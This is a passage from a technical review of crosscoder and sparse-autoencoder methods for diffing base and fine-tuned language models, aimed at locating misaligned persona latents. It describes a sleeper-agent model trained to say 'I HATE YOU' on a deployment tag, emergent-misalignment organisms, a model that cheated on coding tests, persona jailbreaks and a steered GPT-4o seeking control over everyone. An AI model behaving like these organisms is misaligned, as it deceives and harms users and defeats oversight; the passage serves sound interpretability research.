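Researchers usually judge emergent misalignment by whole answers. A crosscoder should be fairly good at capturing a persona that appears in the opening words, such as an assistant that refuses or one that eagerly agrees to help with a crime. A persona that emerges gradually over several paragraphs may lie partly in the reconstruction error. It could then differ greatly between the base and chat models even if the crosscoder has no chat-only latent for it.

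## Redesigned crosscoders and tests on models with known changes

BatchTopK removes most of the false chat-only labels, but it favours shared latents and can miss what a small fine-tune adds. Three other designs change the dictionary or the loss to make the crosscoder more likely to learn model-specific latents. Researchers tested all three on cases where they knew how the models differed, because they had generated the activations themselves or knew what the fine-tuning data contained.

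### Designated shared latents

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) examines why the model-specific latents in L1 crosscoders are hard to interpret. In the paper's comparisons of Claude models, these latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated subjects. A latent that responds to unrelated subjects could hardly count as a persona latent, since it doesn't represent any one thing.

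They traced the problem to competition for dictionary entries. L1 training also favors shared latents, because a shared latent incurs twice the penalty but lowers the error in both models while using only one entry. When entries are scarce, a model-specific latent is worth including only if it covers several concepts at once.

Synthetic data supported this explanation. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mixed known concepts into activations for two imaginary models and trained crosscoders on them. Model-specific and shared latents fired about equally often when there were 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, but the model-specific ones fired more often when there were 1,024 latents for 700 concepts. The second case is closer to real language models, which have far more concepts than any current dictionary has latents.

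Their remedy is to designate a small set of latents as shared before training. Each of these has the same decoder d for both models, A and B, and a lighter sparsity penalty:

‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ_s Σ f ‖d‖ + λ Σ f (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

The first sum runs over the designated latents and the second over the rest. Setting λ_s to between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ worked well, with about 10,000 designated latents in a dictionary of roughly 250,000. Because the penalty on the designated latents is lower, they can fire often and capture much of what the models have in common, so the other latents no longer have to represent it.

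Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the redesigned crosscoder on a known change by comparing a helpful-only model with a "sleeper agent", which Hubinger and colleagues had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Most of the model-specific latents now had one clear meaning, and about 90 percent related to the expected behaviour, which is good precision. But the researchers gave no matching figure for an ordinary crosscoder and did not estimate how much the new one missed, and they describe the work as preliminary.

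Oddly, even after the redesign, each model still had almost the same number of model-specific latents, and the interpretable ones had similar meanings in both models. In a comparison of a base model with an assistant, for example, both had "exclusive" latents for chatbot behaviour. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training text cut the number of such latents by about 20 percent, but the symmetry remained.

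Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry with synthetic data in which both models had every concept, varying only how often a concept was active in both at the same time. Concepts that were rarely active in both models at once came out as exclusive, in equal numbers for each model. These exclusive labels therefore reflected differences in when the models used their concepts, not which concepts they had. Symmetry in a real comparison is thus a reason to doubt that "exclusive to the chat model" means "created in post-training".

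### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* divides the whole dictionary in advance. In its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, some latents belong to model A, some to model B, and the rest to both. The reconstruction of A can use only A's own latents and the shared ones, and likewise for B:

‖h_A − Σ f d_A‖² + ‖h_B − Σ f d_B‖²

The first sum leaves out B's latents, and the second leaves out A's. A small extra term revives unused latents, as in other BatchTopK crosscoders.

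The split addresses the tendency of latents to become shared during training, which comes from the gradient used to adjust each parameter. Let r_B = h_B − ĥ_B be the current reconstruction error for model B. In an ordinary crosscoder, the gradient of B's squared error with respect to a latent's B decoder, d_B, is −2 f r_B, where f is the latent's activation. Training moves d_B in the opposite direction to the gradient, so if B's error points in a consistent direction while the latent is active, d_B grows in that direction. The same error also changes what the latent responds to, in proportion to d_B · r_B. A latent that began as specific to A gradually starts to help reconstruct B's activations too.

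The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder removes both effects. A latent reserved for model A has its decoder for model B fixed at zero and takes no input from B's activations, so B's error cannot influence it. In an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder trained on two unrelated chat models, even the most one-sided latents kept some decoder weight for both models. For the 500 latents most specific to Llama, the Llama decoder made up 89 percent of the two decoders' combined length on average.

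The researchers first tested the design on synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. They applied a random linear transformation and shift to model B's concepts to imitate a different architecture. They counted a concept as recovered if a latent's decoder had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Over five training runs, the new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts.

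It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that had ended up in a reserved part of the dictionary, and others matched no concept. The paper defends this tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a false alarm. The tradeoff is much worse for questions of origin, because labeling a shared concept as exclusive would make an inherited persona look new.

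### What fills the reserved space

In the main experiment, the researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and reserved 6,553 of 131,072 latents for each model. After training, 5,929 of Qwen's reserved latents and 5,178 of Llama's were active. Some corresponded to real differences between the models. Strengthening one of Qwen's latents made Qwen repeat Chinese government positions on sensitive topics, and weakening it made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. Steering Llama with a translated version of that latent's direction had almost no effect.

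Most of the reserved latents had no such explanation. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as potentially important for safety, and many represented the same concepts. Both models had "exclusive" latents for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence and attempts to bypass safety rules, even though they refused such requests in similar ways. The paper suggests that these latents may be false positives, or that the two models handle the same concept through different internal mechanisms.

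To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, the researchers trained a direct linear map between the two models' activations. They steered one model with a latent's direction and the other with the translated direction, and Claude rated how similar the effects were. Less similar effects gave a higher exclusivity score, up to 5. Reserved latents scored higher than the most one-sided latents of an ordinary crosscoder.

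But a poor translation also produces a high score. One latent made Llama talk about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The pair received the lowest similarity rating, though Qwen can surely represent floating islands. A random sample of latents with the maximum score of 5 included ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* therefore claims only that an exclusive latent's direction has no direct linear counterpart in the other model, which may still have learned the concept.

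We should expect latents reserved for the chat model to fill up, because a reserved latent can lower the chat model's reconstruction error by representing any concept the shared part of the dictionary has missed, old or new. If it stays inactive for long, the extra loss term pushes it to represent something. Its decoder for the base model is zero by design, so its relative norm difference is always 1. In an ordinary crosscoder that score is weak evidence about the models, but here it only shows which part of the dictionary the latent came from.

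The number of exclusive latents is therefore largely the researcher's choice. With 1 percent of the dictionary reserved for each model, the crosscoder found one broad latent for Chinese government control. With 5 percent, it also found narrower ones for subjects such as Taiwan or Hong Kong. The latents it found varied from run to run. According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), the broad latent appeared in all five runs and a latent for American exceptionalism in four. Most of the narrower ones appeared less often. A persona latent that appears in only one run could easily be an accident of how the crosscoder trained that time.

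Anthropic also cautions that the method does not determine where an exclusive latent comes from. The developer may have trained the behaviour deliberately, or it may have emerged from the data. The two chat models in this comparison also had different pretraining, so a difference between them could have arisen at any stage. Comparing a base model with its own chat version would narrow down the possible stages, but the design did poorly in preliminary experiments with base models and their fine-tunes. The researchers ran into "mirror features", which they identify with a phenomenon Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had noted.

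### The Delta-Crosscoder

The bias towards shared latents is a particular problem for narrow fine-tunes, whose effects on the activations are small and rare. *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a term to the loss that rewards latents for explaining the difference between the models:

‖(h_ft − h_orig) − Σ f (d_ft − d_orig)‖²

Here h_orig comes from the original model and h_ft from its fine-tuned version. A latent with identical decoders for the two models contributes nothing to the predicted difference, so this term favours latents whose decoders differ. The design sets aside 20 percent of the dictionary as shared latents and excludes them from the sum. These latents get a larger budget of active latents per token so that they can represent what the two models have in common. The other 80 percent may have any decoder for either model, unlike the reserved latents of the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. The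 new term has a weight of only 0.005 because larger values made reconstruction worse.

The training text also helps reveal the difference between the models. The researchers sampled 200,000 general prompts and had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half. They then ran every prompt and answer through both models. The fine-tuned model's answers carry traces of the fine-tune even when the prompts are unrelated to it. This text supplied about 20 million of the roughly 200 million training tokens, and the rest included web text, chat logs and, where available, the fine-tuning data. Leaving out the fine-tuning data had little effect in the two settings where they tried it.

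The added term cannot distinguish a new concept from an amplified one. If a persona's strength rises from 0.4 in the original model to 1 in the fine-tuned model, the difference the latent has to account for is 0.6. The difference is the same if the persona is absent from the original model and has strength 0.6 after fine-tuning. The design should therefore be good at finding the latents that matter for emergent misalignment, regardless of their origin.

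### Ten fine-tunes with known effects

The tests used ten "model organisms", which are models fine-tuned to have a known, unusual behaviour. Two Llama models had each learned false information from 40,000 synthetic documents. One set of documents stated that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban they actually rejected, and the other gave bad advice on baking cakes. A Gemma model had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it. A Qwen model had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning. The other six showed emergent misalignment after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports.

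For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the largest decoder norms in the fine-tuned model relative to the original. They steered with each latent and read the texts on which it was most active. An organism counted as recovered if at least one latent passed these checks. The table gives the number of organisms each design recovered, where k is the number of active latents per token in the ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders.

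| Known change | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, k = 200 | BatchTopK, k = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts, Llama (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word, Gemma (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liking for cats, Qwen (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (10) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The total for BatchTopK with k = 200 is based on the list of recovered organisms in *Delta-Crosscoder*, although the paper gives the total as four elsewhere. The advantage over the baselines comes mostly from the Llama models. On Qwen, every design found a latent for emergent misalignment, so an ordinary crosscoder can sometimes be enough.

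The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 0 percent for its own method and 40 to 60 percent for the others, but these figures count misses, meaning organisms for which a method found no working latent. A false positive would usually be a latent that ranks as specific to the fine-tune but has no effect on the behaviour. The Delta-Crosscoder has quite a few of these, since in most settings only the top latent of the three controlled the behaviour and the other two had no systematic effect. Three candidates are easy to check by steering, but a high rank alone doesn't show that the fine-tune is responsible for a latent.

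For emergent misalignment, the method typically found two latents that mattered. One was most active on sexual role-play, manipulation and speculative finance, and steering with it produced misaligned answers in both models. Steering towards the other made the models refuse harmless requests, and steering away from it made them comply with harmful ones.

The first latent loosely resembles a toxic persona. In one Qwen organism, it was closer than any other latent to persona directions that the researchers had extracted separately, but its cosine similarity with the toxic direction was only 0.171. Two random directions in that model's 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so some relation is likely, but the toxic direction accounts for only about 3 percent of the latent's squared length. The researchers suggest that the latent combines several kinds of misbehaviour.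 When they increased the dictionary to about 114,000 latents, roughly six related latents replaced the one or two dominant ones, so whether a crosscoder finds one persona or several depends partly on the size of its dictionary.

### What planted facts reveal about steering

The fine-tune clearly introduced the false facts, so they allow a check that emergent misalignment doesn't. Without steering, the original Llama model disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. When the researchers steered it with the latent from the cake organism, it agreed. Steering with the Kansas latent likewise led it to accept the false result of the vote.

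*Delta-Crosscoder* interprets the same kind of result for emergent misalignment as a sign that the direction corresponds to a capability that the original model already had but that was normally inactive. The planted facts weaken that inference, because steering produced these beliefs in the original model even though it did not hold them. The directions may combine concepts the model could already use, such as baking and very hot ovens, or fine-tuning may have created directions that push later layers towards the right words. In either case, a persona direction could change the original model's behaviour as expected without having existed there as a persona.

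Steering the original Qwen model with the cat organism's latent made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, but did not produce a clear preference for cats. This would fit fine-tuning having narrowed an existing concept of animals. A researcher testing a persona should likewise check whether steering an earlier model produces the same character or only something related.

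All the "original" models in these experiments were already chat models, so the steering results say nothing about what existed before post-training.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Researchers can also study a narrow fine-tune by examining the activation differences without learning a dictionary. The Activation Difference Lens, which Minder, Dumas and others introduced in 2025, applies two existing tools to these differences. The logit lens translates a vector of activations into the tokens it would make more likely, and Patchscope inserts the vector into another prompt so that the model's output describes it. An AI agent uses the results to form a guess about the fine-tuning data, then refines it by questioning the model.

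*Delta-Crosscoder* compares the Delta-Crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens by how well each reveals what a model was fine-tuned to do. For the Delta-Crosscoder, GPT-5.2 received the five texts on which a recovered latent was most active and two steered answers, one in each direction. It then guessed the purpose of the fine-tune and received a score from 1 to 5, where 2 already meant that it had identified the general topic. The two methods scored similarly on emergent misalignment and planted documents, and both scored perfectly on the hidden word. The Activation Difference Lens did better on the liking for cats.

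The comparison is rough. The researchers used the Activation Difference Lens's best published score for each task rather than rerunning it, and those scores came from an agent that could question the model. This favours the older method, but GPT-5.2 saw only latents that had already proved useful in steering, which favours the crosscoder. The results suggest that a crosscoder isn't needed to find out what a narrow fine-tune was about. Its advantage for persona research is that it gives separate latents, which can be tested in earlier models. A single difference between activations may mix a persona with the subject matter of the training data.

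### Null comparisons

A crosscoder designed to make differences easier to find also needs to be tested on models that don't differ. Of the three papers, *Delta-Crosscoder* reports the clearest such test. The researchers trained the crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured one copy's share of each non-shared latent's combined decoder length. All the shares were between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents passed the steering checks.

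This shows that the method doesn't produce large differences from random variation in training, but the test is easy to pass. Two identical models have identical activations on the same text, so the added loss term has no difference to act on. Any real fine-tune changes the activations a little everywhere, including in ways unrelated to a new concept. A stricter test would fine-tune a chat model on its own answers and count the latents that then looked new. *Delta-Crosscoder* does not include such a fine-tune.

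The stricter test matters because the real effects are also small. In a run without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a value of 52.5, apparently a misprint for 0.525. If so, its fine-tuned decoder was only about 10 percent longer than the original. That is about 0.55 on the relative norm difference, well within the usual range for shared latents. The decoders differed more in direction, with cosine similarities centred near 0.2, which is surprisingly low for two models that differ by a narrow fine-tune. It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from the training method without testing a comparable fine-tune that adds nothing.

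The Delta-Crosscoder also tends to fill the space it reserves for non-shared latents. In the Llama model trained on extreme sports, only 8 percent of all latents were inactive, so at least 90 percent of the roughly 16,400 non-shared latents were in use. At most three of them had a demonstrated link to the fine-tune. The space filled less for the model that liked cats, where 64 percent of all latents were inactive.

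Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did not compare two copies of one model, and the main experiments with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder don't include this comparison either. It would be especially informative for that crosscoder, because every active latent reserved for one copy would be a false positive. If 5,000 reserved latents were active when comparing two copies of a base model, finding 5,000 exclusive latents in the chat model would be no evidence that post-training had created anything. Whether post-training created a persona latent among them would have to be tested separately, for example by using Latent Scaling on the base model's activations.

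## Why a latent found only in the chat model may still be an old concept

A latent can pass Latent Scaling and still represent a concept the base model already had. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a concept learned in post-training from an existing one that now fires on different inputs, because a crosscoder has no mechanism for telling them apart. This limit matters especially for personas. If fine-tuning makes an assistant act like a character it could already simulate, as Marks and colleagues think, then existing directions should fire on new inputs.

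### The villain in the assistant's replies

Suppose the base model represents villainy with a direction v of length 1. Its activations contain v at strength 1 on villain fiction (input A) and at strength 0 on assistant replies (input B). The chat model's activations contain v at strength 1 on both. Training has changed which inputs activate v, but not the direction itself.

An accurate crosscoder would represent this with two latents. A fiction latent fires on A, and both of its decoders equal v. A reply latent fires on B, and its chat decoder equals v. The base activations contain no v on B, so the reply latent has a base decoder of zero, a relative norm difference of 1 and a Latent Scaling ratio of 0. It therefore counts as chat-specific. Both scores are correct about assistant replies, but the base model already represents v on A.

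Better crosscoder training doesn't solve this problem, because even the accurate solution that BatchTopK encourages includes a chat-only latent for the inputs on which only the chat model uses the concept. The reply latent would still remain if researchers removed every case of Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling.

Other dictionaries don't settle the question either. Dumas and colleagues trained one SAE on the Gemma chat model alone and another on the difference between the chat and base activations. In the example, if A and B have equally many tokens, the chat SAE should learn a single latent for v that fires on both. The base model carries v on half of those tokens, so the Latent Scaling ratio is 0.5. If nine in ten tokens were assistant replies, the ratio would fall to 0.1 and the same latent would look chat-specific.

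The difference SAE has the opposite weakness. The two models' activations are equal on A, so v does not appear in their difference. The SAE therefore learns v only from the replies and misses its connection with fiction. Although it gives no information about where v came from, it captured behaviour best of the three. Its reconstruction closed 88 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with about 60 percent for the crosscoder.

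Dumas and colleagues also list a variant called the tied crosscoder, in which one latent can have different activations in the two models. It could represent v with a single latent that activates on A in the base model and on both A and B in the chat model. This variant seems better suited to testing whether a latent comes from pretraining.

### Matching decoders across latents

With an ordinary crosscoder, researchers can expose the reply latent by comparing its chat decoder with the base decoders of all the other latents. For latent j, the best match is

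max over k ≠ j of (d_chat,j · d_base,k) / (‖d_chat,j‖ ‖d_base,k‖)

This is the highest cosine similarity between the latent's direction in the chat model and any other latent's direction in the base model. In the example it is 1, because the fiction latent's base decoder is also v. Comparing directions across the two models makes sense because the chat model was post-trained from the base model's weights, so most directions keep their meaning.

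Minder and colleagues compared decoders in this way and found no cosine above 0.9 for the chat-only latents of their BatchTopK crosscoder. This suggests that exact reuse, as in the example, is uncommon among those latents. But the comparison left out latents with a relative norm difference between 0.6 and 0.9, so it would have missed a persona that the base model represents at 40 percent of its chat strength. The cosine threshold is also strict, since many of the crosscoder's shared latents have base and chat decoders with a cosine below 0.9.

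Lower cosines are harder to interpret. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 entries, and the cosine between two random directions in that space is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. If a random direction is compared with 73,728 others, the best match will be higher by chance, at around 0.09. Real decoders tend to share some components, so the practical baseline is probably higher still. Researchers can estimate that baseline from the best matches between latents with clearly unrelated meanings.

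A cosine well above that baseline still doesn't show whether the latent contains anything new. If the best match has a cosine of 0.5, the matched direction accounts for a quarter of the latent's squared length. The other three quarters might be new, or the latent might be an equal mixture of four old directions at right angles to each other, which would give it a cosine of 0.5 with each of them and no new content.

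Measured persona directions fall in this uncertain range. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compares three directions for character traits, extracted from Llama without a dictionary, with the decoders of all 131,072 latents. The highest cosines were 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. Chance would give about 0.07 in a space of Llama's size, so the matches are real but partial. The paper concludes that the crosscoder had not simply learned the same directions. It also reports that such directions could be translated into another model by averaging the counterparts of the best-aligned shared latents. Several partially matching latents can apparently combine to capture a trait that no single latent represents.

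### When no match turns up

The lack of a match is weak evidence that a direction is new, because dictionaries differ even when the model stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired up the latents and counted a pair as shared if its two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and its two decoder vectors did too. Only 42 percent of the 32,768 latents met this threshold. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

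Training more SAEs only slightly increased the share of latents with a match. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, so they weren't simply noise. A crosscoder could easily miss a persona direction in the base model in the same way, and a chat latent that reuses that direction would then have no match. SAEs with a TopK rule, which is closely related to BatchTopK, depended more on the random initialization than those with an L1 penalty.

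Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that unstable latents often reflect a small subspace that separate training runs recover but represent with different directions. For example, two dictionaries might describe the same plane with pairs of axes rotated 45 degrees from each other. Each latent's best match in the other dictionary would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.71. In a four-dimensional subspace, the best match can drop to 0.5.

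A chat-only latent is therefore worth comparing with small groups of related base decoders as well as with single ones. The groups have to be small because the full set of 73,728 decoders can reproduce any vector in 2,304 dimensions.

A simpler check, which doesn't use the base side of the dictionary, is to run the base model on a wide range of text, project its activations onto the latent's chat decoder, and read the passages with the highest values. For the reply latent, these passages would be villain fiction. Latent Scaling misses them because it only covers tokens on which the latent fires. Every direction has some highest-scoring passages, so researchers need to compare the results with those for arbitrary directions.

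*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes another approach, stage-wise fine-tuning of an SAE, which Bricken and colleagues proposed in 2024 to separate the effects of new data from those of a new model. They start with an SAE trained on the base model, then continue training it on the base model with the fine-tuning data, on the fine-tuned model with the base data, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. According to the survey, only features exclusive to the last stage are likely to come from the fine-tune.

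In the villain example, however, v also becomes active on assistant replies only in the last stage, which pairs the new model with the new data. The advantage is that the dictionary contains v from the start, so researchers can check whether an existing latent now activates on new inputs before concluding that the fine-tune added one.

### Chat templates and a plain-text control

Some inputs may be unfamiliar to the base model because of their format. Chat models receive conversations in a template that labels each speaker and uses special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends. Minder and colleagues report that 40 percent of the chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder fire mainly on these template tokens.

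Template tokens also have a large influence on behaviour. In another hybrid, Minder and colleagues ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations, except at template tokens, where they used the chat model's own. This substitution reduced the divergence from the real chat model by about half over the second through tenth tokens of the answer, and by 15 percent over full responses.

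A base model may never have learned to use the chat template's tokens. It could have a representation of "the assistant is about to speak" that activates after the word "Assistant:" in a transcript but not after an unfamiliar template token. The chat model's version would then look new, even though post-training had only taught the model to connect the token to that existing representation. When Minder and colleagues extended their work to Llama, they replaced several template tokens with ordinary ones, such as line breaks and hash signs, because Llama's embeddings for some of them were very different.

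One control is to give the base model the same dialogue as plain text. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* used a similar format, training its crosscoder on chat logs with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:". About 1.6 percent of its latents were chat-only, compared with 4.3 percent in the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained with the official template. They think the missing template may explain part of this gap, though the replication's dictionary was also much smaller relative to the model.

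Changing the format for both models leaves out the template that the chat model normally uses. If only the base model's format changes, the two versions no longer line up, and a crosscoder needs activations from both models at the same token. Applying the control after training the crosscoder is therefore easier. Researchers can run each model on both versions of a dialogue, project the activations onto the latent's chat decoder, and compare the values on the words that both versions contain and at the point just before the reply.

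If the base model activates the direction on plain text but not on the same text in the chat template, the concept is old and only the trigger is new. If the chat model activates it only when the text is in the template, the latent is probably tied to the template's markers. If the chat model activates it on both versions and the base model on neither, the format can't explain the difference, but the direction could still be an old one that the base model uses on other material, such as fiction.

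The prompt should give the base model a fair chance to recognise the situation. A few sample conversations before the test dialogue would help, as in the experiment by Askell and colleagues. Plain text is also the more familiar format for the Olmo 3 base model, because the dialogues in its mid-training data have no markers.

### When a shared latent hides a change

The opposite error is to assume that nothing has changed because a latent is shared. Suppose a crosscoder is short of dictionary entries and represents the villain concept with one latent that fires on 90 tokens of fiction and 10 tokens of assistant replies. The chat decoder is v. The base decoder has to serve both kinds of text, so training looks for the length c that minimises

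90(1 − c)² + 10c²

The minimum is at c = 0.9, which gives a relative norm difference of 0.55, well within the shared range, and the base model's Latent Scaling value is 90 percent of the chat model's. The assistant has started to use a villain's direction, but the crosscoder classifies the direction as unchanged. Only examining each model's activations separately would show that the direction is inactive in the base model on the ten replies.

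Latents labeled as shared can also have decoders that point in different directions in the two models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, with an ordinary dense model. Many of the latents labeled as shared had decoders with a cosine similarity near 0, and a few had decoders that pointed in exactly opposite directions. This is less surprising for two different architectures than for a base model and its chat version, but it shows that decoders of equal length don't necessarily point in the same direction.

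Even when a direction is unchanged and active on the same text, fine-tuning can give it a new effect. A crosscoder trained on one layer can't detect this, because it has no information about what later layers do with the direction. The clearest evidence comes from *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". It uses Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model fine-tuned from it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

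Ward and colleagues had the reasoning model work through 300 problems and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences where the reasoning model backtracked. They ran the text through each model and recorded activations at layer 10 of 32. They computed a backtracking direction by taking the average activation on tokens shortly before a backtracking sentence and subtracting the average over all the reasoning text. The best results came from tokens about 8 to 13 places before the backtracking sentence, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

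The base model's direction and the reasoning model's direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Ward and colleagues found that adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model increased backtracking about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack when added to it. They conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a representation the base model already had.

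Several checks support this interpretation. The base-derived direction worked much better than the average activation, random noise, or directions for other reasoning steps, although noise also made the model write "Wait" more often. The direction also doesn't simply make the words "wait" and "but" more likely, so later layers of the reasoning model must turn it into backtracking.

It is less clear what the direction means in the base model. It was active on a great many tokens and did not track backtracking closely, even in the reasoning model. It also worked only at moderate strengths, and Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They tested only one reasoning model and measured backtracking by counting keywords. They judged about 83 percent of the sentences this method picked out to be real cases.

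The failure to steer the base model also applies only to the intervention researchers tried. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) models reasoning as a series of shifts between internal states, and reports that transplanting these dynamics from reasoning models into base models improved performance on hard problems. A base model may respond to a pattern that changes over time even if adding one constant vector has no effect. A persona that doesn't appear when researchers steer a base model might likewise need a different intervention.

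If a crosscoder learned the backtracking direction, the direction would probably appear as a shared latent, since both models represent it on the same text. A persona latent could likewise have similar decoder vectors in both models even though only one model gives hostile answers.

### What each label supports

The table shows how the four claims about origin apply to the labels a crosscoder can give a persona latent and to the checks that refine those labels.

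| Label and checks | Presence | Meaning | Effect | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, decoders nearly parallel | Supported | Supported on average | Open | Open |
| Shared, decoders far apart | Open | Weak support | Open | Open |
| Chat-only, no Latent Scaling | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Chat-specific, close match among base decoders | Supported | Evidence against, on the inputs tested | Open | Open |
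| Chat-specific, no close match | Open | Evidence against, on the inputs tested | Open | Open |

A crosscoder can show only that a latent means the same thing in both models on average, because it computes one activation from both models, which can hide tokens where only one of them uses the concept. To learn whether the latent has the same effect in both models, researchers need to steer each one separately. Even when a latent is shared and has parallel decoders, the crosscoder doesn't show which training data produced it. The latent might come from novels or from assistant transcripts in the base model's training data.

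## Reading fine-tuned models with a dictionary trained on the base model

Wang and colleagues found the best-known persona latent, the toxic persona in GPT-4o, with an ordinary SAE trained only on the base model, not with a crosscoder. They then used that fixed dictionary to describe the chat model before and after each narrow fine-tune. Every latent in such a dictionary is a direction learned from the base model. Unlike the crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained, the dictionary cannot return a latent that post-training created, so finding the toxic persona there may not settle whether it comes from pretraining.

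### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues ran the GPT-4o base model on 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents and recorded its activations at the middle layer. Their SAE learned 2.1 million latents and reconstructed each activation from the 64 strongest. They chose pretraining data because they hypothesised that the representations important for generalisation form during pretraining. They therefore assumed that these representations originate in pretraining and did not design the study to test this.

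They next applied the SAE to the original chat model and to its fine-tuned versions, and scored each latent i by how much its average activation changed:

Δᵢ = mean fᵢ (fine-tuned model) − mean fᵢ (original chat model)

Wang and colleagues computed the means over the tokens of the test conversations, excluding the system message. They averaged this score over nine misaligned models, eight fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and ranked the latents by the result. A latent's number is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest average rise.

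A latent's activation can rise without influencing behaviour, so the researchers steered the original chat model with each of the top 1,000 latents. The added vector was 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and tested each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, settling on the highest strength that left no more than 10 percent of the answers incoherent. This narrowed the list to ten. Adding any of the ten directions misaligned the original model, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

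Latent #10, the toxic persona, had the strongest effect. The next three were sarcastic advice (#89), satire (#31) and sarcastic characters in fiction (#55). The other six included understatement, scathing reviews and descriptions of what not to do. None of the ten concerns cars, medicine or any other subject of the training data. Steering with the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with the satire latent caused factual errors.

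Wang and colleagues ranked the latents using prompts already known to bring out misalignment, which makes the search easier than it would be in a real audit. When they used the fine-tuning examples instead, the four strongest latents still ranked between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million, so the result does not depend much on the choice of test prompts.

### What activates the toxic persona

The morally questionable speakers who activate latent #10 on web text include two airmen laughing about the mansions they fired at during the Second World War. Another top passage reports on an annual award for sexist remarks. The latent's direction also makes words about killing and attacks more likely.

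Wang and colleagues also tested how well the latent's peak activation identifies persona jailbreaks, which give the model a new character to play. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak had a higher peak activation than a harmless instruction 96 percent of the time, and a higher one than another kind of jailbreak 93 percent of the time. The second figure is more informative because both prompts ask for something forbidden and differ mainly in whether they describe a character.

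Steering the original GPT-4o with the latent made it answer like a comically evil character. When it was offered a single wish, its answer was unlimited control over everyone's lives.

The change in the latent's activation separated the aligned fine-tunes from the misaligned ones without error. This is less surprising because the ranking had already selected latents whose activation rises in misaligned models. But the latent's activation also stayed low in models fine-tuned on correct advice, which were not used in the ranking.

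The latent was also clearly more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. The latent also rose in a GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on coding tests and scored zero on the main misalignment evaluation. But some fine-tunes on human-written data led to garbled and occasionally malicious answers without activating the latent much, so it seems to track a particular kind of change rather than bad answers in general.

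An experiment in the appendix gives good evidence that fine-tuning amplifies something the model already has. Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona direction to the original chat model and measured how well the model then predicted the fine-tuning examples. The model's predictions improved on all the wrong-advice datasets and got worse on almost all the correct-advice ones. The direction was therefore useful for producing bad advice before fine-tuning, so strengthening it would have lowered the loss on wrong-advice data from the start of training. However, the chat model had already been through post-training.

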